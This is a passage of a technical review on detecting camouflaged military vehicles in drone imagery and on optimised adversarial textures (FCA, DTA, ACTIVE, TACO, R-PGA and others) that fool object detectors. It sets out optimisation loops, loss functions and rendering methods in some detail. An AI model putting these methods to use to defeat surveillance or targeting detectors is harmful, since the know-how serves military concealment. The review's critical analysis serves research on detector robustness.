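The lower rows of the table help separate the two effects. Stein and colleagues used two generative image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, to add camouflage to photographs of bare vehicles from written instructions, producing 1,080 edited pictures with each model. When Qwen's edits made up a quarter of the training images, the detector's score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, although it had never trained on a photograph of a really camouflaged vehicle. The edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points, or 44%.

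If camouflage caused the whole loss, at least that much of it was due to a gap in training. The camouflage permanently removed at most the other 16.7 points, and probably less, because training on real photographs of netted vehicles might have recovered more. The researchers also kept the version of each detector that did best on bare vehicles, so they may have discarded versions that did better on camouflaged ones.

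As a crude control, the researchers laid parallel black bars over 20 to 40% of each picture instead of realistic camouflage. Training on these pictures raised the score by 5.8 points. Black bars look nothing like branches, so this part of the gain presumably came from the detector learning to recognise a vehicle by the parts still visible. The realistic edits from Qwen added another 7.3 points.

Training on poor imitations of camouflage can make a detector worse. Neither editing model reproduced multispectral covers well from a written description, and training on Qwen's edits lowered the multispectral score from 75.4 to 70.9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures, each a real photograph of a covered vehicle and a copy with the cover digitally removed. When the improved edits made up half of the training mix, the score rose to 79.8, but the detector did worse on foliage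 than it had with the ordinary Qwen edits. Training only on Qwen's edited pictures lowered the overall camouflage score to 54.9, slightly worse than using none.

An adversarial texture therefore has to beat two baselines, even in close photographs. Netting lowers performance by about 26 points for a detector trained only on bare vehicles, and by about 13 for one trained on Qwen's edits. The second detector is the fairer comparison, because its training required no photographs of camouflaged vehicles and did not measurably reduce its performance on bare ones. All these figures come from a single detector design and a small test set.

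### Datasets of camouflaged vehicles

Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) write in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* that military datasets for training detectors are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe earlier work in which simulated images of military vehicles improved a detector that had only a few real images to train on, and more varied simulations improved it further.

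In *Extraordinary MHNet*, Liu and Di (2023) introduced MHCD2022, a public set of 3,000 images of camouflaged military subjects, and a detector built for them. They reported that earlier methods performed poorly on these images. In *MilDetr*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built another specialised detector and blamed other methods' poor results on the confusing appearance and contours of camouflaged targets.

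Vehicles are scarce even in MHCD2022. People make up 76% of the labelled objects in its training images, while the class "military vehicle", which excludes tanks, has only 145 examples, according to *Distribution-Aware Synthetic Data Refinement for Lightweight Military Camouflaged Object Detection* (Truong, Tran and Phan, 2026). Truong, Tran and Phan trained six YOLO detectors small enough to run on a drone. The detectors' AP@0.5 ranged from 81 to 86 for people, 66 to 80 for tanks and 20 to 42 for other military vehicles.

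The shortage of training examples, rather than camouflage, probably explains much of the difference in the last range, because the detectors find people in the set well even though they are camouflaged too. The dataset has no matching pictures of vehicles without camouflage, so it can't be used to test this.

Truong and colleagues then tried to fill the gap with real photographs restyled to show other weather and with computer-rendered images of camouflaged vehicles. They used the network to select the half of the rendered images most similar to real ones. The score for "military vehicle" rose in five of the six detectors, in one case from 20 to 41, but the score for tanks fell in four. If vehicles are as rare in the 600 test images as in the training set, the test images contain only about 36 vehicles, so changes of a few points mean little.

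Digitally applied patterns can produce far lower detection scores. Gulrez, Culpepper and colleagues (2024), in *VSAI*, used generative AI to make camouflage patterns and applied them to targets in Cityscapes, a standard set of street photographs. The YOLOv8 detector then scored only 7.2 in mAP@0.5. Because the test used altered street scenes, it is a poor guide to how well military paint hides a real vehicle in a wood.

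### Small targets seen from a drone

The number of pixels a vehicle covers depends on its distance and on the camera:

pixels across = (vehicle length ÷ distance) × (focal length ÷ pixel size)

The drone used by Wang, Lin and colleagues carried cameras for polarised light, for red and near-infrared bands, and for heat. Its polarisation camera has a 16 mm lens and 3.45-micrometre pixels, so a tank hull seven metres long would span about 32 pixels at 1 km and 11 at 3 km. In the thermal camera, which has a 19 mm lens and 12-micrometre pixels, the same hull would span 11 pixels at 1 km and fewer than four at 3 km. A gun barrel 20 cm thick would be less than one pixel wide at 1 km even in the polarisation camera. Distance alone therefore removes many of the details that a net would have covered. A longer lens brings them back but narrows the area the drone can search.

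The targets in their experiment were scale models of tanks, missile vehicles and a jeep, placed in woodland, grassland, suburbs and other settings. Each filled between 0.014 and 0.031% of the polarisation image, equal in area to a square 26 to 39 pixels wide at full resolution. The researchers trained a separate YOLOv5s detector for each camera.

| Camera | mAP@0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
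| Polarisation | 77.2 | 0.917 | 0.616 |
| Red and near infrared | 75.7 | 0.923 | 0.586 |
| Thermal | 73.1 | 0.873 | 0.522 |
| All three combined | 82.7 | 0.899 | 0.704 |

With a single camera, the detectors missed between 38 and 48% of the targets. They had trained on camouflaged examples of the same five models, so a lack of camouflaged vehicles in the training data does not explain the misses. Either the camouflage or the small size of the targets had removed too much information. The experiment can't show which, because it included no photographs of the models without camouflage.

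The combined system accepts a target when at least two cameras detect it or when one detector is more than 75% confident. This raised recall to 0.704, which means the system still missed about three targets in ten. The improvement suggests that some of the information missing from one band was available in another. The system processes each set of images in 16 milliseconds on the drone's onboard computer, so an attacker would not have to send the pictures elsewhere for analysis.

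Scale models reasonably approximate the number of pixels a distant vehicle occupies in an image, but they do not reproduce a warm engine, a hot exhaust or several kilometres of haze. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge the gap between models and real deployments and plan to test on real camouflaged targets.

Other data on distant or thermal views have different weaknesses. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a set of mid-wave infrared videos of military vehicles, recorded by day and night at distances from 1 to 5 km. The vehicles drive in rough circles in front of similar, unmoving backgrounds. Successive frames are almost identical, so thousands of them add little variety, and a detector trained on them may learn features of the test range as well as the vehicles.

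Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, report an mAP@0.5 of 68.0 for "thermal" drone images of military targets. They made these by converting ordinary photographs to grey and recolouring them to look thermal, so the images contain no information about heat. The plain grey versions scored 60.3, almost eight points lower, even though the recolouring added no information. Gaps of that size between separately trained detectors are therefore weak evidence about camouflage or sensors.

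Retraining may also be less effective for small targets. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that a method that trains a network to ignore differences between settings has brought only limited gains in object detection. One explanation is that the background dominates when objects fill so little of the image.

### Human observers in the Czech trial

In the Czech field trial by Vitoul and colleagues, students did all the searching, and no software analysed the drone's pictures. The researchers warn in their introduction that image-recognition algorithms can easily defeat traditional camouflage that has not been adapted to them, but the trial did not test this against a neural detector.

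The paper reports that natural camouflage reduced human observers' detection by up to 35% with most of the instruments. It also gives natural camouflage a "concealment effectiveness" of nearly 90% against the naked eye, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% of objects that observers found without instruments. If only a tenth of the observers had found one of the six objects, the overall rate could not have been higher than 85%, even if they had all found the other five. The trial is therefore better evidence that grass and branches reduce detection than of the size of the reduction.

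## How is an adversarial texture computed?

An adversarial texture changes only the colours of a vehicle's painted surfaces. Unlike nets and branches, it does not cover the wheels, windows and outline, which a detector relies on. The designer finds the colours in software, using a 3D model of the vehicle and working backwards from the detector's score.

### The optimisation loop

Most published textures come from CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on driverless cars. It runs on Unreal Engine, which game studios use to draw realistic scenes, and it supplies streets, vehicles and weather. The designer usually starts with a texture of random colours and then repeats five steps:

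1. Choose a batch of conditions: where the vehicle stands, where the camera is, how far away it is and how the light falls.
2. Draw the vehicle with the current texture under each of those conditions.
3. Run the detector on the pictures and note its confidence in each.
4. Calculate how a small change in each texture colour would change that confidence.
5. Shift every colour slightly in the direction that lowers the confidence.

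Wang and colleagues made their FCA texture against YOLOv3 in five passes through 12,500 simulated images. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) uses CARLA to design textures against driverless cars with several cameras. It reports a computing time of about 20 hours on one graphics processor, which an army could easily obtain.

In mathematical terms, the designer wants the texture T* with the lowest average loss:

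T* = arg min over T of E_c [ L( D( R(T, c) ) ) ]

Here c is one set of conditions, R(T, c) is the picture of the vehicle with texture T under those conditions, and D is the detector. The loss L is a number that rises with the detector's confidence. E_c is the average over all conditions, and the designer estimates it from one batch at a time.

A pattern optimised on a single picture may stop working when the camera moves a little or a cloud covers the sun. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a remedy called expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern's average effect over a range of views. The method treats the rendering of a 3D object as one of the transformations, and the researchers used it to make physical objects that fooled image classifiers from many viewpoints. The average covers only the conditions that the designer samples, so a texture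 optimised at five metres in a sunny town may not work in fog or at a kilometre.

### Why rendering is the hard step

Step 4 relies on the chain rule of calculus. For each texture colour, the designer multiplies three rates of change and adds up the results over all the pixels that the colour affects:

change in loss per unit of texture colour = (change in loss per unit of confidence) × (change in confidence per unit of pixel colour) × (change in pixel colour per unit of texture colour)

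A designer with white-box access can calculate the first two from the detector. The third depends on how the renderer turned texture colours into pixels. A game engine does not supply it, because the engine outputs a finished picture without recording how each pixel depended on each texture colour.

Finding an adversarial texture by trial and error would take far too long. A pattern of 64 by 64 squares, each with three colour values, has 12,288 numbers to adjust. Changing each number once, and rendering all 12,500 of Wang and colleagues' training views after each change, would require about 150 million images.

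Ordinary renderers also produce abrupt jumps in colour, because for each pixel they take a colour from whichever piece of the surface is in front. These jumps can occur at the edge of a door, behind a mirror or across a seam in the texture, and a gradient is of little use there. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a renderer that replaces the jumps with gradual transitions. It blurs edges with an S-shaped curve, treats hidden surfaces as partly transparent and blends neighbouring texture colours.

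### CAMOU and the first black-box methods

The first designers worked without gradients from the renderer. In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) trained a second neural network, a clone, to imitate the simulator and the detector together. The clone receives the pattern, the background and the vehicle, and predicts the detector's score (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Because the clone is differentiable, the designer can use its gradients to search for a pattern with a low predicted score. The simulator then draws the vehicle with that pattern, and the detector scores the picture. The designer adds the result to the clone's training data and continues to alternate between training the clone and searching for a better pattern.

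The alternation is necessary because the clone predicts the score without rendering the vehicle, so its predictions can be wrong. A search may find a pattern with a low predicted score but a high real one. Adding that pattern to the training data corrects the error, but a clone trained on only a limited number of patterns will make others.

*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes a method that worked without a clone or access to the detector's internals. It searched directly among small mosaics, which were then enlarged and repeated across the vehicle. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, because later designers found ways to compute a gradient through the rendering step.

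### FCA's mesh renderer

FCA (Wang and colleagues, 2021) used a renderer that represents the car as a mesh of small polygons and supplies approximate gradients, which let the designer trace the detector's score back to the colours on each polygon. FCA's texture covered the whole body except the glass, tyres and lights. Earlier textures had covered only the roof, bonnet and doors, and could fail from angles where little of the pattern was visible.

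The renderer drew only the car, so the researchers pasted it into a CARLA street scene:

final picture = m × rendered car + (1 − m) × CARLA picture

The mask m is 1 for pixels on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere. In pictures made this way, the texture reduced the share of correct detections from 82–92% to 29–34% across four detectors that it was not optimised against.

Seven of FCA's eight authors listed the Chinese Academy of Military Science as their affiliation, but the paper is about a passenger car and civilian traffic surveillance.

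Pasting the car into the street scene makes the picture less realistic, because the renderer lights the car separately and leaves out the shadows and reflections that would connect it to the street. The optimisation then finds colours that work on a dull, evenly lit car, which may not match how the car looks outdoors.

### DTA's recolouring network

*DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) kept the game engine's realistic pictures and trained a network to recolour the car in them. The engine first drew the same car, in the same place and light, in many flat colours. The network was given a picture of the car in one colour and a new colour, and learned to produce the picture the engine would have drawn in the new colour. Once trained, it could recolour the car with a multicoloured pattern, and gradients could pass through it.

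A year later, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, found that a simpler network worked just as well. It estimates two quantities for each pixel and colour channel:

pixel colour = a × texture colour + b

The factor a is how strongly the paint shows in the picture. The term b is light that reaches the camera regardless of the paint, such as a reflection of the sky. In an invented example, two neighbouring patches of paint have brightness 0.6 and 0.2. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.02, as might happen under an overcast sky, they appear as 0.56 and 0.20. In strong glare, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, they appear as 0.82 and 0.74. The difference between them shrinks from 0.36 to 0.08, so the detector receives a much fainter pattern. The same effect explains much of FCA's trouble in the simulator test below.

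The simplified network also needed much less training. ACTIVE used nine colours instead of 50, which cut the training set from 281,250 images to 50,625 and the training time from 20.4 hours to 3.7 on one processor. The network's pictures matched the engine's almost as closely, scoring 0.985 instead of 0.986 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

DTA's weak point was that it placed the pattern inaccurately. It tilted a flat sheet of repeated pattern to match the camera angle and laid it over the car in the picture. The placement is roughly right for a door but wrong for a curved wing or a sloping bonnet.

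DTA and ACTIVE share two authors who worked for South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, a government body that develops military technology. The agency also funded ACTIVE. Both projects mainly targeted ordinary cars, and ACTIVE added a truck and a bus in testing. The agency's role shows military interest in the technique, but neither paper reports a trial on a military vehicle.

### ACTIVE's triplanar mapping

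ACTIVE replaced the flat sheet with triplanar mapping, a technique that game designers use for terrain. The simulator supplies a depth image, which gives the distance from the camera to each visible point on the car. Software uses these distances to calculate each point's position and the direction the surface faces there. It then projects the pattern onto each point from the front, side or top, whichever the surface faces most directly.

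A point on a car door faces sideways, so the software chooses its colour using its position along the car and its height. If the pattern repeats every metre, a point 2.3 metres along and 0.8 metres up takes the colour 0.3 metres across and 0.8 metres up the pattern. For a point on the roof, the software uses its position along and across the car instead.

This method needs no texture map made for a particular vehicle, so the same pattern fits a hatchback or a truck. Suryanto and colleagues optimised one pattern across five cars, using 15,000 images from 250 places. The camera stayed five metres from the car and pointed down at 15 degrees, with 12 positions around the car. To add variety, they randomly shifted and resized the pattern, changed the brightness and contrast of the finished images, and shrank some images to as little as a quarter of their size. At that size, a car five metres away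 appears about as large as one 20 metres away, which is still much closer than the ranges at which armies need concealment.

Designers disagree about repeated patterns. Wang and colleagues argued that a repeated pattern is just one small patch, and may fail from some angles or at long distance. The DTA paper argued that repetition makes a car look more alike from different angles, which should help, and that a repeated pattern is easier to apply because it doesn't have to line up with particular panels. Later results suggest that realistic rendering matters more than this choice, since ACTIVE lowered scores sharply with a repeated pattern and TACO, described below, did so with a pattern made for a particular truck.

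### What the designer minimises

DTA's loss lowered only the confidence for the target class, so a detector could still draw a box around the car and call it something else. ACTIVE's loss multiplies class confidence by objectness, which is YOLOv3's score for whether a box contains any object:

loss = −log(1 − s), where s is the highest value of class confidence × objectness

The search for the highest value covers every class and every box whose IoU with the car's true box is above 0.5. A box with a "car" confidence of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.8 has a score s of 0.72, which gives a loss of −log(0.28), or 1.27 with natural logarithms. If a new pattern lowers the objectness to 0.1 without changing the class confidence, s falls to 0.09 and the loss to 0.09. ACTIVE's tests discarded boxes that scored below 0.30, so the detector would now report nothing, even though "car" is still the most likely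 class for the box.

The logarithm makes confident detections count for more. At s = 0.72, a small reduction in the score lowers the loss about three times as much as the same reduction at 0.09. This can change which texture the optimisation selects. Suppose one texture gives scores of 0.05 in three conditions and 0.95 in a fourth, while another gives 0.29 in all four. The first has the lower average score, 0.275 against 0.29, but the detector still finds the car in one condition. The average log loss is 0.79 for the first texture and 0.34 for the second, so the optimisation selects the second, whose scores are below the threshold in all four conditions.

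ACTIVE's loss ignores boxes with an IoU below 0.5, which may include a confident box around only the front half of a vehicle. An AP@0.5 test also counts that box as a miss, although a drone could still aim at it.

FCA's loss adds up the predicted box's overlap with the true box, its objectness score and its confidence in "car". *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) targets YOLOv8, which has no separate objectness score. Its loss counts a box if more than 60% of the box's own area lies within the truck's true box. A box around the cab alone therefore counts, so the loss covers most of the boxes that ACTIVE's rule misses.

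The exact loss seems to matter less than the rendering. Suryanto and colleagues tested ACTIVE with and without its parts, on a car that scored 93.0 in AP@0.5 without a pattern. Replacing DTA's loss with their own, with the rest of ACTIVE unchanged, lowered the score only from 24.7 to 22.5. Triplanar mapping and the random changes to the pictures together lowered it from 59 to 24, averaged over several versions of the loss. In TACO, by contrast, adding a penalty on box overlap lowered the score of Faster R-CNN, which the texture was not optimised against, from 48.8 to 37.9. The choice of loss may therefore matter more when the texture has to work on such a detector.

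### Smoothness and background colours

An optimisation that only lowers the detector's score tends to produce something like coloured static. This fine speckle is hard to print, and from a short distance it blurs into an average colour. Designers therefore add a smoothness term, which raises the loss when neighbouring squares of the texture differ. In ACTIVE, a difference of 0.1 between neighbours adds 0.11 to this term and a difference of 0.9 adds 2.30, so the optimisation keeps a sharp edge only where it lowers the detector's score enough to outweigh the penalty.

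ACTIVE has a further term for colour. Software groups the pixels of all the background pictures into a few dominant colours, and each square of the texture adds to the loss according to its distance from the nearest of them. The total is:

total loss = attack loss + 0.25 × smoothness term + 0.25 × colour term

Without the colour term, the texture is brighter and more varied. The term is a limited form of background matching, because it compares colours one square at a time and doesn't account for the size and shape of the patches. A texture could satisfy the term fully and still have street-grey and brick-red shapes where no street or brick would have them. The colours also come from a simulated town, so a unit in a forest would have to repeat the optimisation with forest pictures. Matching the background also reduces the texture's performance, as a later section discusses.

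Dimitriu and colleagues tried a range of weights for TACO's smoothness term and found that values between about 0.01 and 1 worked best. At 100, the smoothing was so strong that the texture became almost plain black and hid very little.

### From the designer's pictures to the full simulator

A low score in the designer's own pictures means little if those pictures are unrealistic. To check for this, Suryanto and colleagues used YOLOv3 to score each texture twice, on the same model of car in the same simulated town. The first score used pictures from the pipeline that produced the texture, and the second used pictures of the patterned car rendered in Unreal Engine with full lighting and materials. They included Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), a 2021 method that patterned only part of the car.

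| Texture | AP@0.5 in its own pipeline | AP@0.5 in the full simulator | Share of the drop that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare car) | – | 99.57 | – |
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 | 32% |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 | 15% |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 | 70% |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 | 94% |

The last column assumes that the bare car would also score 99.57 in each method's own pictures, which the researchers did not test.

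FCA's texture nearly halved the detector's score in its own pipeline but hardly affected it in the simulator. Suryanto and colleagues attribute the difference to reflections from the simulated car's metallic finish, which washed out much of the pattern, as in the glare example above. FCA's renderer could not draw such reflections, so the optimisation did not account for them.

DTA did better because its network was trained on realistically lit images. Its flat projection still misplaced parts of the pattern, so the texture on the finished car differed slightly from the one tested during optimisation. ACTIVE corrected the mapping and kept nearly all of its effect.

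ACTIVE's developers ran this comparison, in the kind of simulator they had designed their method for. But other researchers also found FCA weak. Liu, Yan and colleagues applied it to the whole body of a different simulated car in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), and YOLOv3's share of correct detections fell only from 83.9% to 68.2%.

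The 7.29 is also a favourable figure for ACTIVE, which had a higher, and therefore worse, score in a later test with more varied camera positions. Both columns come from simulations, so they show how much effectiveness a texture loses between a crude simulation and a good one, but not the further effects of dirt, faded ink and a real camera.

### TACO: a military truck

TACO brought the method closer to military use. Dimitriu and colleagues chose the M923, a US Army cargo truck, and rendered it in the newer Unreal Engine 5. They changed only the parts that crews normally paint, such as the bodywork and the tarpaulin, and left the wheels, bumper and exhaust stacks unchanged. The painted parts make up about 5% of the model's polygons but probably much more of its visible area, because flat panels need few polygons and wheels need many.

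The renderer works in two stages. A differentiable mesh renderer first places the texture precisely on the truck, without realistic light. A neural network then adds light and shadow, guided by a picture of the same truck in plain grey. Any variation in brightness on the grey truck must come from the light, so the picture shows where the shadows fall. The researchers trained this network on 4,000 textures, including 300 from Van Gogh's paintings and 2,000 of random noise, so that it would work on whatever texture the optimisation produced.

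They compared the finished texture with the truck's plain colour, a simple military camouflage pattern and random colours. The table gives the results for YOLOv8, the detector they optimised against, and for FCOS, another detector, on pictures taken from 5 to 35 metres away.

| Texture | YOLOv8: AP@0.5 | YOLOv8: truck found | FCOS: AP@0.5 | FCOS: truck found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 73.0 | 74.5% | 63.6 | 74.8% |
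| Ordinary camouflage | 80.6 | 82.4% | 63.2 | 77.2% |
| Random colours | 67.1 | 68.1% | 59.5 | 69.6% |
| TACO | 1.0 | 1.0% | 24.1 | 55.1% |

YOLOv8 detected the truck more often in ordinary camouflage than in its plain colour, and almost never with the TACO texture. The texture reduced FCOS's average precision (AP) by more than 60%, but FCOS still detected the truck in over half the pictures. False detections may explain part of this difference, because they lower AP without hiding the truck. The researchers noticed that the texture made YOLOv8 detect objects in the empty space around the truck.

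The near-zero score on YOLOv8 may be too low. The researchers set aside 8,000 pictures from eight positions for testing, but one passage in the paper describes the optimisation as running on "the 8000 unseen samples". That may be a slip, since another passage gives 17,000 training pictures. If it is accurate, they optimised the texture on the test pictures, and scores in new places would probably be higher.

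### PAV-Camou: textures for existing vehicles

A texture made on a computer model still has to be applied to a real vehicle. FCA stores its colours on the model's polygons, and researchers have often reproduced such textures by 3D-printing a small car, but that method can't put the texture on an existing truck. Liu and colleagues designed PAV-Camou so that someone could print the texture as flat sheets and stick them on the vehicle.

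This depends on the map that links the flat sheet to the curved body. A poor map stretches the pattern in some places and squeezes it in others. The researchers adjusted the map by hand in 3D-modelling software, working outwards from the centre of each surface to keep the stretching small. Some distortion always remains because a curved panel cannot lie flat.

Like TACO, PAV-Camou combines two kinds of rendering. A differentiable renderer draws the patterned panels, and CARLA draws everything else, including the windows, wheels and street. On a 1:20 model car, the texture worked less well when the researchers left out either the realistic rendering or the adjusted map. They note that the distortions from a poor map are hard to see, so a crew might not notice that its stickers no longer match the design.

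Liu and colleagues also left out every view from more than 45 degrees above the horizontal, because the detectors already did badly at those angles and often labelled the car a "cell phone". These detectors were trained on everyday photographs, which rarely show cars from above. A detector used on military drones would presumably be trained on aerial pictures, and might recognise a vehicle well from the angles left out of PAV-Camou.

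### R-PGA: photographs instead of a simulator

RAUCA (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) combines exact texture mapping with a network that reproduces the surrounding light and weather. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated vehicle with one reconstructed from photographs. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Software adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match photographs of the real object, and the result is realistic and differentiable.

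Ordinary splatting stores reflections as part of each blob's colour, so a blob can have a different colour from each direction. An optimisation can therefore give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no paint could do. R-PGA avoids this by separating the surface's own colour, its albedo, from its shininess and from the light that falls on it. The optimisation changes only the albedo, and the designer can vary the light freely.

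An army could apply this method to its own vehicles by photographing them, without a detailed computer model. R-PGA still relies partly on simulation, because Lou and colleagues used CARLA pictures to train the separate network that repaints the background to match each change of light.

R-PGA also changes how the designer samples conditions. Lou and colleagues plotted where three earlier textures failed and found that the failures clustered at similar camera angles, even though the patterns were different. They attribute this to the car's shape and its unpatterned parts. Uniform sampling mostly selects easier views, so the average loss can look good even if the car remains detectable from a few directions.

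Their remedy is to divide the conditions into bins, each with a difficulty score that the software updates whenever it uses the bin:

new score = 0.5 × old score + 0.5 × latest loss

The chance of choosing a bin is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. A bin with a score of 0.9 is therefore chosen about 2.2 times as often as one with a score of 0.1. Every bin starts with a score of 10, so the software chooses untried bins first.

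Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling minimises a smooth upper bound on the worst loss rather than the average loss. The result holds exactly only if every difficulty score equals the current loss, but the method uses running averages. The sampling may also favour hard views only mildly. If the loss is the detector's confidence in one picture, it lies between 0 and 1, so after the initial phase the hardest bin is sampled at most about 2.7 times as often as the easiest. R-PGA still scored lower than the earlier textures in its authors' tests, which a later section examines. If some views are difficult for every pattern, an opponent who knows the vehicle's shape could send drones from those directions.

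### Other designs from 2026

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use a 3D model. A generative model edits photographs so that the vehicle resembles its surroundings and the detector performs worse. The paper acknowledges that this does not account for the vehicle's shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint. The output is a picture of a camouflaged car, and someone would still have to turn it into a pattern that works from every side.

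Other designers keep the 3D pipeline but optimise the texture against several detectors at once, whose gradients can conflict. One detector's score might fall if the roof were redder and another's if it were greener, so adding their gradients cancels much of the change. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues measure this conflict as the cosine of the angle between two detectors' gradients. A value near 1 means the second detector adds little new information, and a strongly negative value means the two gradients point in largely opposite directions. The researchers choose detectors between these extremes, then rotate the conflicting gradients towards a shared direction before changing the texture.

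## Does an optimised texture hide more than an ordinary pattern?

In simulation, the best adversarial textures lower a detector's score well below what a camouflage or random pattern achieves on the same vehicle, even when the designers had no access to that detector. In the main test on cars, though, an ordinary pattern accounts for about half of the drop on detectors the designers couldn't access, and several early adversarial textures did worse than ordinary camouflage. No published trial compares an optimised texture with a camouflage net.

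### ACTIVE against random and camouflage patterns

Suryanto and colleagues compared ACTIVE with two ordinary patterns in the CARLA simulator: a random pattern and a "naive" camouflage pattern. In the first test, they put the patterns on an Audi that they had also used to design the ACTIVE texture. In the second, they used five cars that were not part of the optimisation and a mostly newer set of detectors. The camera stood 5 to 15 metres away, on all sides of the car and up to 45 degrees above the horizontal. The second test used 14,400 pictures for each pattern.

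The table gives AP@0.5 for the class "car". The "pattern" column shows the fall from the bare car to the naive camouflage, and the "optimisation" column shows the further fall from the naive camouflage to ACTIVE. The ACTIVE texture was optimised only against YOLOv3.

| Detector | Bare | Random | Naive | ACTIVE | Pattern | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First test* | | | | | | |
| YOLOv3 | 90.67 | 70.01 | 60.26 | 19.52 | 30.4 | 40.7 |
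| SSD | 92.20 | 79.01 | 59.48 | 33.56 | 32.7 | 25.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.84 | 74.41 | 58.71 | 41.70 | 29.1 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.30 | 69.09 | 67.21 | 45.08 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| *Second test* | | | | | | |
| YOLOv3 | 85.98 | 66.93 | 60.73 | 22.55 | 25.3 | 38.2 |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54 | 85.65 | 69.62 | 41.55 | 22.9 | 28.1 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.20 | 69.59 | 55.68 | 30.38 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.55 | 70.43 | 64.08 | 42.00 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
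| Deformable DETR | 83.83 | 47.77 | 49.91 | 14.69 | 33.9 | 35.2 |
| Pyramid Vision Transformer | 88.59 | 78.42 | 67.45 | 51.54 | 21.1 | 15.9 |

In the first test, the ordinary pattern lowered YOLOv3's score by 30 points, and optimisation lowered it by another 41. For Faster R-CNN, the drops were 29 and 17 points. Across the eight detectors other than YOLOv3, the average drops were 27 and 24 points.

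The naive pattern was almost as effective on the other detectors as on YOLOv3, which makes sense because it wasn't designed with any detector in mind. The gain from optimisation was about 40% smaller on those detectors. An army that doesn't know which detector the enemy uses should plan on the smaller gain.

How much of the fall is attributed to optimisation depends on which ordinary pattern is the baseline. The random pattern was weaker than the naive one on every detector except Deformable DETR. With the random pattern as the baseline, the pattern accounts for 16 points of the average fall across the eight detectors and optimisation for 34. The naive pattern is the stricter baseline and the more relevant one for an army, which can already paint camouflage on its trucks. Neither baseline completely isolates the effect of optimisation, because ACTIVE's texture also differs from both patterns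 in colour and patch size.

Suryanto and colleagues designed the ACTIVE texture against a detector, which draws boxes around objects, but it also worked against segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They tested three of these networks, trained on street scenes or everyday photographs. The networks correctly labelled 90 to 93% of the car's pixels when it was bare, 50 to 75% with naive camouflage and 17 to 32% with ACTIVE. For two of the three, switching from naive camouflage to ACTIVE reduced accuracy more than adding naive camouflage to the bare car had.

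The naive pattern is a coat of paint on civilian cars in a simulated town. It has no net or branches to break up the outline, and the simulation doesn't model heat. Suryanto and colleagues included it to test how detectors perform on arbitrary textures, not to model what an army would do in that terrain. Properly matched paint might have scored lower, and a net lower still.

### Early textures that lost to ordinary camouflage

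Older adversarial textures did much worse in the same test. On YOLOv3, the car scored 76.92 with FCA's texture and 88.53 with DAS's, against 60.26 with the naive pattern. Both textures also did worse than the naive pattern on the other three detectors in the first test.

The two black-box methods, CAMOU and the 2020 mosaic search, did about as well as the naive pattern on YOLOv3, scoring 59.20 and 58.02. On SSD they scored 68 and 71, about ten points worse than the naive pattern. Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), which puts adversarial patches on the bonnet, doors, roof and back, did worse than the naive pattern on all six detectors in the second test. DTA was the only one of the six earlier designs that did better than the naive pattern on every detector.

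Some of these designs were at a disadvantage. UPC was aimed at Faster R-CNN, glare in the simulator washed out much of FCA's pattern, and Suryanto and colleagues re-created several of the rival textures themselves. Even so, the results show why a bare vehicle is a poor baseline. FCA lowered YOLOv3's score by 14 points, but the random pattern lowered it by 21.

ACTIVE's physical test has this weakness. Suryanto and colleagues printed two model cars, one bare and one with the adversarial texture, but none with ordinary camouflage. The difference between the two cars therefore includes whatever effect any bold pattern would have had.

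### Ordinary camouflage on a simulated army truck

TACO's test is closer to the military case because its vehicle is an army truck. Dimitriu and colleagues applied every pattern to the same painted parts, which make up about 80% of the truck's visible surface.

In this test, ordinary camouflage barely hid the truck. Five of the six detectors found it slightly more often in camouflage than in its plain colour, and the sixth, Faster R-CNN, found it in 82% of pictures instead of 87%. On average, the five detectors that TACO was not optimised against found the truck in 73% of pictures in plain colour, 74% in camouflage, 70% in random colours and 28% with TACO. Since random colours lowered detection by only 3 percentage points, nearly all of TACO's effect came from optimisation.

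Dimitriu and colleagues also optimised a new DTA texture for their truck. It gave lower AP (29 to 45) than ordinary camouflage (63 to 81) on all six detectors. This result, from a different vehicle and simulator, supports the ranking in ACTIVE's test, although both teams were comparing DTA with their own newer method.

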